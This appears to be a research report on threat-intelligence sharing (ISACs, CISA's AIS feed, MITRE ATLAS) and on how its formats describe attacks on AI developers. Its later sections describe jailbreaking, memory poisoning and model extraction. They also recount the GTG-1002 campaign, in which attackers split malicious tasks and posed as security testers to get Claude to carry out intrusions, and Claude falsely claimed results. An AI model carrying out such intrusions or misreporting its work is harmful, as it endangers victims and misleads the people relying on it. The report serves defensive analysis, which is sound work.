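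Soltra's software, Soltra Edge, collected threat intelligence from many sources, converted it to STIX and sent it on over TAXII. Anyone, inside or outside banking, could download the basic version free. By late 2016, more than 2,800 organisations and governments in 75 countries had the software, according to the company's own count in CyberScoop's *Soltra to be shut down by financial sector partners*. The count doesn't show how much each of them shared, and some may have received far more than they sent.

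Soltra Edge linked its users directly to one another, which left the company little to charge for. In 2015 the company launched Soltra Network, a paid central service to route data between them, but people familiar with the effort told CyberScoop that attempts to make money from it had floundered. In November 2016 FS-ISAC and DTCC announced that they would close the venture. Later that month the security company NC4 bought it instead, and its founder said that the next version would carry an annual license fee, according to CyberScoop's *Soltra saved*.

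The formats outlasted the business. The head of OASIS, which maintains them, said at the time that more than 50 products used them and called Soltra a catalyst for the growth of threat intelligence. He had reason to praise Soltra, and the US Department of Homeland Security had also backed the formats, so it is hard to say how much Soltra contributed to their spread. Still, its free software let thousands of organisations use STIX before most security products could read it.

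In 2016 U.S. Bank was using Soltra's automated alerts, which could have made a firewall block an address within seconds. Witty said the bank had not switched that function on, and he doubted that anyone else had. He thought automatic blocking would require both a highly trusted source and a highly reliable indicator.

### Why eight carriers built a second center

On 19 May 2026 AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo announced the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or C2 ISAC. It is a non-profit whose first board consists of the eight companies' chief information security officers, according to AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026). Valerie Moon, a former senior official at CISA and the FBI, runs its daily operations. C2 ISAC is the closest existing model for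 a center of frontier AI developers because its members are a few large rivals, each represented by its head of security.

The carriers already had a center, the Communications ISAC, whose origins go back to 1984 and which is housed within CISA. Mayer (2025), of the trade association USTelecom, told a Senate subcommittee that carriers also received classified briefings every two weeks and took part in several joint bodies with federal agencies.

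Mark Clancy, T-Mobile's chief security officer and a member of the new board, told Cybersecurity Dive that some companies had been hesitant because the old center was within the government. He said companies review their posts more carefully when agencies are in the channel, but can be "a little more raw and early" among themselves. Carriers had held back reports of activity that looked minor and later proved to be part of something larger.

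This kind of caution is harmful when one attacker is in several networks at once. The Chinese espionage campaign Salt Typhoon got into at least nine US telecommunications networks, according to Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, who spoke at the same April 2026 House hearing as Visner (2026). Clancy said the response to Salt Typhoon had made it much clearer that companies need to work together privately.

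He also described how carriers cooperated against SIM boxes, devices that criminals use to send spam calls and messages that are hard to block. T-Mobile learned to recognise the boxes and told other carriers what to look for, and they found and blocked boxes on their own networks. One carrier could not have dealt with the problem alone, because a server on one network may control a box on another. AI developers face a similar problem when someone spreads a distillation campaign over accounts with several of them.

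The carriers still plan to share information with the government. They will stay in the Communications ISAC, partly because the new center deals only with cybersecurity and leaves physical hazards to the old one. They also plan to pass findings to federal agencies after discussing them among themselves and choosing the useful ones. The agencies will then depend on the carriers' judgment of what is useful, and they will get the information later than if they had taken part in the discussions.

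Clancy's explanation is credible because he admits that his own industry shared too little, but carriers may also have another motive. Mayer testified against detailed security mandates, arguing that companies share less when any lapse could have regulatory consequences. Carriers that want to avoid such mandates have reason to keep agencies at a distance. The government had also withdrawn from some cooperation. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security suspended an advisory council that gave legal protection to confidential meetings between companies and agencies, and Montgomery said industry leaders then canceled meetings. Clancy wants a replacement for that council, so he evidently does not see a private center as a substitute for talking to the government.

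C2 ISAC expected to begin operations in June 2026, and its founders' statements at the launch describe their hopes for it. Clancy himself said it would not be fully effective with only eight members.

### Who pays

Members pay for most centers. Visner, who chairs the Space ISAC's board, said its more than 120 industry and academic members are its main source of funds, as in other sector centers. At FS-ISAC, large banks pay more than small ones, and a US community bank or credit union with assets under $1 billion can choose to receive only the most critical warnings.

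The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, by contrast, serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and federal support that began in 2005 kept membership free. On 6 March 2025 the federal government canceled its funding for ten categories of the center's work, including threat analysis and help during incidents, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC® Membership FAQ*. The Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs the center, spent about $1 million a month to make up for the lost funding. The federal agreement expired on 30 September 2025, according to SecureWorld's *Federal Support for MS-ISAC Ends as CISA Shifts Cybersecurity Model* (2025), and members had to pay from then on.

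Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that the center had 18,574 members on the day it lost the funding and 5,618 in mid-June 2026, a fall of about 70%. Of those that remained, 2,895 belonged because their state had bought a membership covering all its localities. Center for Internet Security's *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* (2026) announces that the center has passed 5,000 members under the new model. That is a fair achievement for a center that had never charged for membership, but it is little more than a quarter of the earlier number.

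The fees look modest. Governments with annual budgets under $25 million pay $1,495 a year, the lowest rate that Cybersecurity Dive reported. But many states had already passed their budgets, which made the fees harder to pay. Washington State left because of a deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost access with it. Kentucky left after its officials reviewed the state's security programs and decided that membership was not worth the money, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A free center cannot easily tell which members value it and which merely signed up, and the Multi-State center found out only when it began charging.

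Former members can still read public versions of the center's analysis, but about two weeks after current members do. That delay is most of what they lost by leaving, and it matters because indicators quickly become outdated.

A sister center for election offices, run by the same non-profit, closed after losing its federal agreement in February 2025. Its difficulty was partly legal, since many states forbid their election officials to accept help from a group without such an agreement, according to StateScoop. A future AI center should avoid depending on one federal agreement for either its money or its members' permission to take part. The largest AI developers can afford dues, but small ones might need a subsidy. The Multi-State center now gives free or discounted membership to 254 of its 1,592 smallest members.

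### Who contributes and who only reads

Contributing to FS-ISAC is voluntary, and the smallest institutions can join only to receive warnings, so a large membership does not show that many members share anything. The center encourages contributions. Candidates for the regional committee that sets the threat level need a record of sharing, and public news counts as a submission only if the member can connect it to something at its own firm. The rules do not include a figure for how many members contribute, but they provide for closing automated feed accounts that nobody has used for 90 days, which suggests that some firms request the feed and then do not read it.

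The amount of data the Multi-State center collected fell only slightly after it lost 70% of its members. It still collected data from about 400,000 protected computers and other devices and nearly 1,100 network intrusion sensors. The drop would have been much larger if the departing members had supplied data in proportion to their numbers. Most likely, a minority of members, probably the larger governments, supplied most of the data.

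Other explanations are possible. Some equipment may still have been reporting from the thousands of localities that had neither paid nor canceled. The center had only recently begun to remove them, starting with those that made little use of its services. The figures also come from the Center for Internet Security, which is trying to persuade members that the service is as good as before. They count automatic data, which members supply without deciding to share each item. Written reports of the kind that carriers withheld from the Communications ISAC could follow a different pattern.

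### The group of eight

In 2016 eight of the largest US banks also wanted their own group within FS-ISAC because hackers were more likely to target them than the other members, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. FS-ISAC already had a couple of dozen subgroups, including a council of 3,500 community banks and credit unions, and its board decides whether to approve new ones. That October the eight banks launched the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center, which had its own entry criteria, funding and governance, according to CyberScoop's *Big banks form new cyber resilience center*. FS-ISAC provided the infrastructure at first and planned to distribute the new center's products to all its members.

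The banks wanted a group whose members had similar problems, the carriers wanted one without government agencies, and both settled on eight companies. AI developers are starting with a group of about that size, the Frontier Model Forum's six-company pilot, but they lack the wider membership that FS-ISAC gave the big banks. If a few developers shared only with each other, smaller AI companies and the hosting providers that attackers use would get nothing unless someone prepared versions of the intelligence for them.

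Leaving out the sender's name protects a bank among thousands reasonably well but gives little cover among eight carriers or six AI developers, so each member of a small group has to trust the others with its name. REN-ISAC, the center for universities and research networks, bases this trust on individuals. It describes itself as a private community of trusted representatives, and REN-ISAC (2022) sets out procedures for vouching for candidates and objecting to them. The security chiefs on C2 ISAC's board could do the same informally, although this kind of trust is lost when a company replaces its security chief.

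Penalties also become harder to use. FS-ISAC can expel a bank that misuses information and lose very little. If C2 ISAC expelled a carrier, the other seven would lose warnings from an entire national network, so a member that knows this has less to fear from breaking the rules.

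## The US government's automated indicator feed

Sector centers choose their members and usually charge them. The US government tried a free feed, open to almost any organisation, in which computers exchange indicators with little human involvement. CISA runs the feed, called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which started in March 2016. Congress called for such a system in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which also gives legal protection to companies that use it. According to CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS)*, participants include companies, federal agencies, state and local governments, sector centers, and foreign governments and firms.

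### From one sender to every participant

Suppose Lab A, the fictitious developer whose checkpoint an attacker copied, wants to send the attacker's address to everyone on the feed. It must first accept CISA's terms of use, install software that can exchange STIX files over TAXII, sign an agreement to connect its system to CISA's, and tell CISA which internet address it will connect from. It also needs a digital certificate from an approved provider and may have to pay for it.

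Lab A's software then uploads the record to CISA's server. A program there checks for personal information and refers possible matches to an analyst, who deletes the information unless it bears directly on the threat. For example, an email address that the attacker used for phishing could stay. CISA withholds Lab A's identity unless Lab A agrees to reveal it, according to CISA's *How Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Works*. In the current version, AIS 2.0, each organisation that asks for anonymity gets its own pseudonym, which should let recipients see that two records came from the same anonymous source.

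CISA adds an "opinion" score that shows how far other sources confirm the record, and recipients can filter by it. Any participant can then fetch the record from a public collection. A second collection serves federal agencies, and a third serves companies that have signed a closer cooperation agreement with CISA.

Some indicators come from the government's classified sources. CISA's analysts remove the secret material before sharing the indicators, but the background can remain classified, according to *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The recipient may therefore get an address without learning why the government considers it dangerous.

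### Who connected, and how much they shared

The DHS inspector general has audited the feed every two years. The 2016 indicator count below comes from its report *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), and the other figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
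|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | about 180,000 |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10,281,582 |

Total participation nearly tripled by 2020 and then fell by 65%. These numbers understate the feed's reach because they count only direct connections. Sector centers and security vendors can pass the indicators on to their own members and customers.

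Two organisations caused most of the swings in volume. One federal agency had supplied about 9 million records, and the total fell by 92% when it stopped in 2022. The recovery in 2024 came from a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March and forwards its customers' indicators. It supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one.

The yearly totals also count many records twice. The 2024 figure is the sum of 4,955,678 records in the public collection, 5,319,753 in the federal one and 6,151 in the third. The platform accounts for about 4.4 million records in each of the two large collections, most likely the same records. Without the platform's records, the 2024 total would be about 1.5 million, modestly above the 2023 total.

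Even the raw counts for 2019 and 2020 are doubtful. The auditors could not confirm the reported growth of more than 162% between those two years. CISA's staff could not query the database because they had lost their reporting tool in 2018 to a staff shortage, and they gave the auditors contradictory diagrams of how data moved through the system.

### Why so few participants sent anything

Sending a record takes very little effort once an organisation has connected, but hardly any organisations did so. According to DHS OIG, only 2 of 188 participants shared indicators with CISA in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018. Participants can receive the feed without contributing to it, so AIS had the usual free-rider problem, and there were no peers to notice who wasn't sharing.

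The auditors also recorded other reasons for not sharing through AIS. Small agencies and companies could write up an attack and email the report, but lacked the staff to convert it into the format AIS requires. Some agencies did not want their information to reach foreign participants. Others had policies that allowed them to share only within their own sector, and AIS had no sector-specific collections. Some believed they had nothing unique to offer.

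These explanations come mostly from federal agencies, because the 2015 Act told inspectors general to study the barriers between agencies. Companies may have faced different barriers, such as fear of lawsuits. The missing sector collections would also matter to an AI developer, because it could not use AIS to warn other developers without sending the warning to hundreds of unrelated organisations.

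The platform that joined in 2024 offers one way around the conversion problem. Its customers contribute data to the platform, which passes the indicators to AIS, so no customer has to prepare a STIX file for the government. This produces many indicators, but without the explanation a human analyst would add.

### Indicators without an explanation

DHS OIG interviewed 17 participants in the program for its 2020 audit, and 11 said the indicators lacked the background they needed to decide what to do. Six had to add information from other sources, and five called the program effective or helpful. In the 2022 audit, most of the eight participants interviewed also said the indicators lacked background. Some had received false alarms about harmless addresses, and CISA responded by improving its list of known good indicators. In a separate review, the inspector general of the intelligence community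 found that much of the information did not show why an indicator was bad or whether it was still relevant.

These samples are small, and the latest is the least reliable. The auditors contacted 135 participants for the 2025 report, and the 10 that replied, all private organisations, said they found AIS useful. Organisations that had lost interest in the feed were probably less likely to reply.

The lack of context was partly deliberate. At a public meeting, an official said that a STIX file could have thousands of fields and that the government had narrowed them to the critical ones, partly to protect privacy (transcript in ISAO SO, 2016). The 2022 audit found that AIS restricted some fields that would have supplied context and let senders leave others blank.

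CISA's priorities also changed. Early on, an official named Cruz told The CyberWire that the program was about "volume and velocity". By December 2023, Michael Duffy, then a CISA associate director, had written in the post *Enabling Threat-Informed Cybersecurity* that practitioners still wanted speed but now "value context, precision, and tailored insights over volume and velocity alone". He added that commercial products already met most organisations' needs, which is another possible reason for the fall in participation.

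Neither the Treasury nor the Office of the Director of National Intelligence received indicators through AIS in 2023 and 2024, according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). The Treasury launched its own automated feed in May 2024, with sources chosen for financial institutions. Recipients had told CISA they were less concerned about the volume of AIS data than about the difficulty of picking out what applied to their sector, so a feed for one industry was a sensible response.

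### How other feeds compare

Researchers have studied commercial and public feeds more closely than AIS. In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues compared dozens of feeds, mostly lists of internet addresses, and found that most addresses appeared in only one list. In *A Different Cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues compared two leading paid services and found that, for 22 attacker groups both vendors claimed to track, their indicators overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0% on average. When both listed the same indicator, one vendor's entry appeared on average a month after the other's.

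Lab A's indicator was set to expire after 30 days, so a recipient who got it a month late would have had almost no use for it. The auditors judged that CISA had quickly relayed the 34 unclassified records they sampled from 2023 and 2024, but quick relay does not help if the sender waited weeks before submitting a record.

The small overlap could mean that each vendor sees part of the attackers' infrastructure that the others miss, which would be a reason to share. It could also mean that many entries are errors nobody else would list. Either way, it weakens CISA's opinion score, which depends on other sources confirming a record. If feeds rarely overlap, a correct indicator will often go unconfirmed, and a recipient who filters for high scores will discard it.

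Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence. These customers cared more about saving their analysts' time than about complete coverage. AIS took up analysts' time for many recipients, who got a large volume of free data and had to work out what it meant.

Both studies are several years old, and vendors may have improved since. A newer measurement, which Vasan and colleagues cite, found that 67% of security vendors analyse threats but only 17% share intelligence. Threat data is these companies' business, so they should have less trouble with formats than a hospital or a small agency. But some of them sell their findings, which gives them a reason not to share that most AIS participants did not have.

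### Whether better staffing would have saved it

AIS's defenders can fairly reply that the government never ran the program properly. It had no dedicated staff in 2017 and 2018, and its manager gave it half her time in the first year and a fifth in the second. Participants asked for training in using the indicators and sending their own. CISA lost two more contractor positions in August 2021 when funding ran out. In a 2024 audit, the inspector general blamed the drop in use on a lack of outreach, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

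Some of the decline looks like an onboarding failure. CISA shut down the old version of AIS in May 2023, and the number of participants fell from 135 in 2022 to 88 in 2023, perhaps partly because some organisations never moved to the new version.

But participation grew fastest between 2016 and 2020, when the program had hardly any staff, and halved in 2021. Lack of money is not a full explanation either. CISA spent $31 million on information sharing in 2021 and $35 million in 2022, according to The Record, but it could not give the auditors a detailed breakdown, so it is unclear how much went to AIS. The low rate of sending in 2017 and 2018 was among organisations that had already connected. Training would have helped those that did not know how to send a record, but it would not have given the others a reason to send one.

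The format was part of the problem too. CISA planned to upgrade AIS by December 2018 but did not finish until March 2022, partly because it was waiting for OASIS to complete the new versions of STIX and TAXII. The upgrade added fields for context and the opinion score. Participation still fell for another year and recovered only slightly in 2024. The better records did not bring many organisations back, though some had probably found other sources by then.

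The government's auditors also see the feed's history more favourably than these numbers suggest. GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015*, the congressional watchdog's review of the 2015 Act, credits the law with the development of automated sharing tools and states that organisations outside the federal government previously had no readily available way to share. This gives the Act too much credit, since banks already had FS-ISAC and Soltra's free software, but it is a fairer description of organisations that belonged to no sector center.

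### The feed's uncertain position in 2026

The 2015 Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and the auditors asked whether AIS would continue without it. CISA replied that it had no near-term plans to end the service. It also promised to weigh the costs and benefits by 30 June 2026 so that its leaders could decide the feed's long-term future if Congress did not renew the law. Congress extended the law to 30 January 2026, according to IC OIG.

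AIS costs about $1 million a month to operate, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants in 2024. That is expensive for a list of addresses, but the cost per organisation protected is lower if sector centers and vendors pass the data on widely.

CISA intends to make AIS part of a larger platform, Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services, which would combine its own analysis, partners' information and commercial feeds. Duffy expected the transition to take about two years from the start of 2024, with AIS available throughout, but it has taken longer. A federal procurement forecast, listed on HigherGov as *Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services (TIES) Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence (CTI) Platform*, gave a contract value of $50 million to $100 million and an expected award date of April 2026. The forecast does not commit the government to buy anything, and the auditors found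 in 2025 that CISA's senior leaders had not yet approved even the outline of the plan.

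## MITRE ATLAS and the AI attacks that the common formats describe badly

Better context in the government's feed would have done little to help developers share information about attacks on AI models, because the feed relies on formats that OASIS designed for attacks on ordinary computers. MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a companion to ATT&CK, fills part of this gap.

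### How ATLAS relates to ATT&CK

ATLAS copies ATT&CK's structure of tactics and techniques, and some of its content. In the October 2021 release, 14 of the 16 tactics came from ATT&CK (MITRE ATLAS, 2021). The other two covered getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it. The techniques specific to AI include jailbreaking (writing a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards), planting false information in an AI agent's memory, and working out from a model's answers whether a particular record was in its training data.

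Because ATLAS borrows from ATT&CK, some behaviours have two identifiers. Registering a domain for use in an attack is T1583.001 in ATT&CK and AML.T0008.002 in ATLAS. The sharing platform MISP also carries the ATLAS entry. Software that searches shared records has to treat the two identifiers as equivalent.

MITRE illustrates the techniques with case studies. One, ShadowRay, concerns Ray, a program for running AI workloads on many machines at once. Ray let anyone who could reach it submit jobs without authorisation, and security scans did not flag this because people disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) reports that unknown attackers exploited it for seven months to steal data and mine cryptocurrency, and puts the cost of the hijacked machines at almost $1 billion. After reading the case, a developer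 that uses Ray could check its own installation without needing any indicator.

Since September 2025 MITRE has labelled each ATLAS technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic test, or "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. An analyst deciding what to search for in last month's logs would start with the realized techniques.

The catalogue has grown quickly. The figures for November 2025 come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's change log.

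| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |

Some of the recent additions to ATLAS cover AI agents, models that can use software tools and act on their own. The security company Zenity helped MITRE write the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques for them. In February 2026 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS to find the steps that attackers needed. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a move to monthly releases and a first "rapid response" report on a new threat. Monthly releases suit a fast-changing field, but companies that share records will more often be using different versions of ATLAS.

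In 2024, Colter and colleagues converted ATLAS to a STIX 2.1 bundle modeled on ATT&CK's and combined the two, so Lab A can link an indicator to an ATLAS technique just as it linked one to T1537. MITRE also distributes ATLAS as a YAML file with its own layout, and added the maturity labels there. A lab that loads only the STIX version should check whether that version includes them.

### MITRE's AI Incident Sharing scheme

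A catalogue of attack types depends on people reporting new ones. MITRE opened a website for such reports in September 2024 and announced the scheme in October as AI Incident Sharing. MITRE says that anyone may submit an incident, and that it then considers the submitter's organisation for a trusted group that receives the reports. CISA's feed, by contrast, gave participants everything whether or not they contributed.

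The report form is based on a STIX 2.1 bundle. Colter and colleagues wanted it to record the AI components affected, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the incident. Recipients get an anonymised version with the technical content. Colter and colleagues compare the scheme to CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities, and to ASIAS, through which airlines pool safety data. They do not explain how MITRE anonymises reports, which matters to AI developers because there are so few of them that technical detail alone could identify one.

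Fifteen organisations worked with MITRE on the 2024 project, including FS-ISAC and several banks and security vendors. Microsoft was the only one of them in the Frontier Model Forum's sharing pilot.

There is little public evidence that organisations use the scheme. Sundar (2025) presented it as a basis for the next year's work. A year later Cunningham and Dotter counted more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies, but they did not mention the scheme or give a number of incidents received. Confidential reports may have informed some of the case studies, and MITRE has reason to publish little because it promises secrecy. Still, it could publish a total without revealing anything about any one victim, and it would have an interest in doing so if the total were large.

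Public collections offer a rough comparison. The AI Incident Database had 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to Krawczyk and colleagues, but it covers harm of every kind, including a fatal self-driving car crash and a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error, and it doesn't depend on victims coming forward. AVID, an open database where contributors report flaws in AI systems, is closer to MITRE's scheme, and it showed only ten reports, two of them from 2025.

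### Four events in the existing formats

Together, ATT&CK, ATLAS and STIX can record part of any attack on an AI developer, but how much they leave out depends on the attack. The table shows four events that a developer might want to warn others about.

| Event | What fits | What has no agreed field in STIX 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies model weights from cloud storage | ATT&CK's T1530 and T1537, ATLAS's Exfiltration via Cyber Means, and STIX objects for the file, the address and the receiving account | That the file is a model, and which one |
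| A prompt defeats a model's safeguards | ATLAS's LLM Jailbreak | The prompt, the model's answer, and the model version |
| Thousands of accounts harvest a model's outputs | ATLAS's Extract AI Model, and STIX objects for each account and address | Why the accounts belong together, and how much they took |
| A customer uses the model to break into other companies | ATT&CK techniques for each step against the victims, and T1588.007 for obtaining an AI tool | Which steps the model carried out on its own, and the model version |

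Weight theft is the easiest of these attacks to describe in the common formats. Lab B can search for the address and the receiving account without knowing what the intruder took, and its analysts can read what was taken in the description.

A jailbreak is harder to record. Lab A could store the text of a prompt in STIX in several ways, such as a note attached to another object, a file, or an indicator written in a pattern language that matches text. Because nobody has agreed on one of these, Lab B's software would have no set place to look. Searching for the exact text would also miss most reuse, since an attacker can reword a prompt in seconds. Krawczyk and colleagues therefore examine ways to measure how similar a new item is to a known one.

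Lab B would probably get more from trying the prompt on its own model, and for that it needs the whole conversation and the version of the model on which the prompt worked. In STIX, an analyst who regards the model as the attacker's tool would record the version in a tool object, while one who regards it as the target would use a software object. The version is not enough in either case, because a developer can change the filters around a model without changing its name, so a useful record would also give the date on which the prompt last worked.

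Such a record is also a working attack, so Lab A would have to tightly restrict access to it. Secrecy matters less for prompts that are already public. Colter and colleagues mention a person known as Pliny the Prompter, who uses X and GitHub to post methods for jailbreaking the latest models.

In the constructed theft, the receiving account was a good indicator because both labs used the same cloud provider. In the third event, harvesting through many accounts, each AI developer issues its own account numbers, so Lab B cannot match a list from Lab A to its own accounts. Email addresses, payment details and internet addresses could match, but many of these are personal information of the kind that Lab A's analyst removes before sharing.

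Lab A can put the accounts in a STIX grouping or link them to an intrusion-set, but Lab B also needs to know why Lab A thinks they belong together. Perhaps they sent near-identical prompts, paid with the same few cards, or were opened within the same hour. STIX has no agreed field for any of this, so the reason ends up in a free-text description. A description of how the accounts were registered would also stay useful longer than the list of accounts, because an automated registration system can replace banned accounts quickly. Google Cloud reports that attackers now use such systems, along with specialised middleware, to get around usage limits.

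### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

The fourth event has happened. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

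The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The framework split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a vulnerability and writing and using code to exploit it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude also made false claims, such as having obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

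The 13-page report describes the attack in prose, in six phases from choosing targets to handing over access. It contains no addresses, domains or file hashes, and no ATT&CK or ATLAS numbers. It also gives no evidence for the link to China. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, later gave a reporter some evidence, including infrastructure that overlapped with earlier Chinese operations and working hours of nine to six with weekends off.

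Outside analysts objected quickly. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," as quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He added that defenders could already detect the techniques the report described. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted prompts, code samples and examples of where the model failed. Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical information, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

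In reply, Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to give them to the general public. Outsiders cannot check how much it sent or when.

The missing indicators hindered verification more than detection. SC Media listed technical indicators among the things that would have strengthened confidence in Anthropic's claims, but noted that their absence did not disprove the claims. Indicators would have helped detection less because the attackers mostly used open-source testing tools, whose hashes would also match legitimate testers' copies, and because many of the addresses would have been stale two months after the intrusions. Beaumont's own remark that existing detections cover the techniques also supports this.

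Easterly's list was closer to what another AI developer needed. Google or OpenAI would have wanted to know the false identities the attackers used, how they divided up the tasks, and the rate of requests at which Anthropic became suspicious. Anthropic outlined the first two and wrote that requests reached several per second. STIX has no agreed field for most of this detail, so even a developer willing to share it would have had to write a document.

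### What happened when others added the technique numbers

MITRE later supplied the mapping that Anthropic had left out. The campaign's ATT&CK entry lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all of them ordinary, such as scanning for vulnerabilities (T1595.002) and using stolen credentials (T1078). It includes T1683, Generate Content, for the documentation that Claude wrote during the attacks. MITRE introduced that number in April 2026, so the current entry dates from at least five months after Anthropic's report.

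MITRE's analysts worked from Anthropic's summary, and their mapping has weaknesses, as one would expect. They list Compromise Infrastructure: Server (T1584.004), the technique of taking over somebody else's machine, because the attackers ran dedicated testing servers. In its account, Anthropic does not report that the attackers had hijacked those servers.

In June 2026 Anthropic published its own count in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which attributes 30 techniques across 13 tactics to GTG-1002. The paper names three that the group used inside victims' networks: remote login by SSH (T1021.004), exploiting remote services (T1210) and archiving collected data (T1560). MITRE's entry includes none of them. A defender who built a detection plan from that entry would have missed methods the attackers used to move between machines, although Anthropic knew about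 them. If Anthropic had included the technique numbers in its original report, MITRE would not have had to guess, and the numbers would not have identified any victim.

Guru and colleagues also examined how well ATT&CK describes this kind of misuse in general. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to classify. From summaries of each account's activity they extracted 13,873 observations, all of which fit existing ATT&CK categories. They scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm.

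The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). GTG-1002 scored 100, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques, and several low-risk ones used more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK has no technique number for what made the group dangerous, which was its use of an agent to link many steps and decide between them without a person.

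They designed the score themselves, and it counts the model's contribution, so it will tend to rank a heavily automated attack high. No outside group has checked it against the damage the accounts did. Whether or not the score is sound, readers can't tell from a list of 26 or 30 ordinary techniques whether ten people carried them out over months or a few operators did so in days. Defenders need to know that to judge how fast they must respond.

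Part of the analysis was out of date before it appeared. Guru and colleagues used ATT&CK version 18 and found T1562, Impair Defenses, in 54.9% of accounts. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*, MITRE had already withdrawn the T1562 identifier in April 2026, moving part of the technique to a new one, T1685, and renumbering the rest.

### Proposals for new techniques and fields

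Attempts to name the ways attackers use language models go back to February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI described how five state-linked groups had used them. Microsoft listed nine techniques, including "LLM-informed reconnaissance" and "LLM-enhanced scripting techniques", and said it would work with MITRE to add them to ATT&CK or ATLAS. Most of the techniques were familiar activities done with a chatbot's help.

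ATT&CK now lists some uses of AI as separate techniques. T1588.007 covers obtaining AI tools, and version 19 added T1682, for querying public AI services during reconnaissance, and T1683. According to MITRE, version 20, released in October 2026, adds more AI techniques and a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the existing tactics to cover the behaviour they found missing, and they say that Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

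Cisco has proposed a larger vocabulary. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, divide attacks on AI into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, and add 25 categories of harmful content. Direct prompt injection, for example, is AITech-1.1. They also intend to publish known indicators for particular threats. They compare frameworks across seven areas and rate Cisco's as covering all of them and ATLAS as missing four, including agents and the tools they use. That rating looks harsh for December 2025, since MITRE had added agent techniques to ATLAS that September.

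A STIX record can hold Cisco's ID numbers in the same list of external references that holds T1537, without any change to the format. But Cisco's catalogue overlaps with the other two, so analysts have one more way to label the same prompt differently.

A wider group of specialists also wants common terms. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a ranking of areas of work by more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. Information and incident sharing came second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness, and the paper's agenda includes harmonised terminology. Several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that tests AI developers' security, and they disclose that the company could profit from more security standards. They do not list information sharing among the recommendations that match its business.

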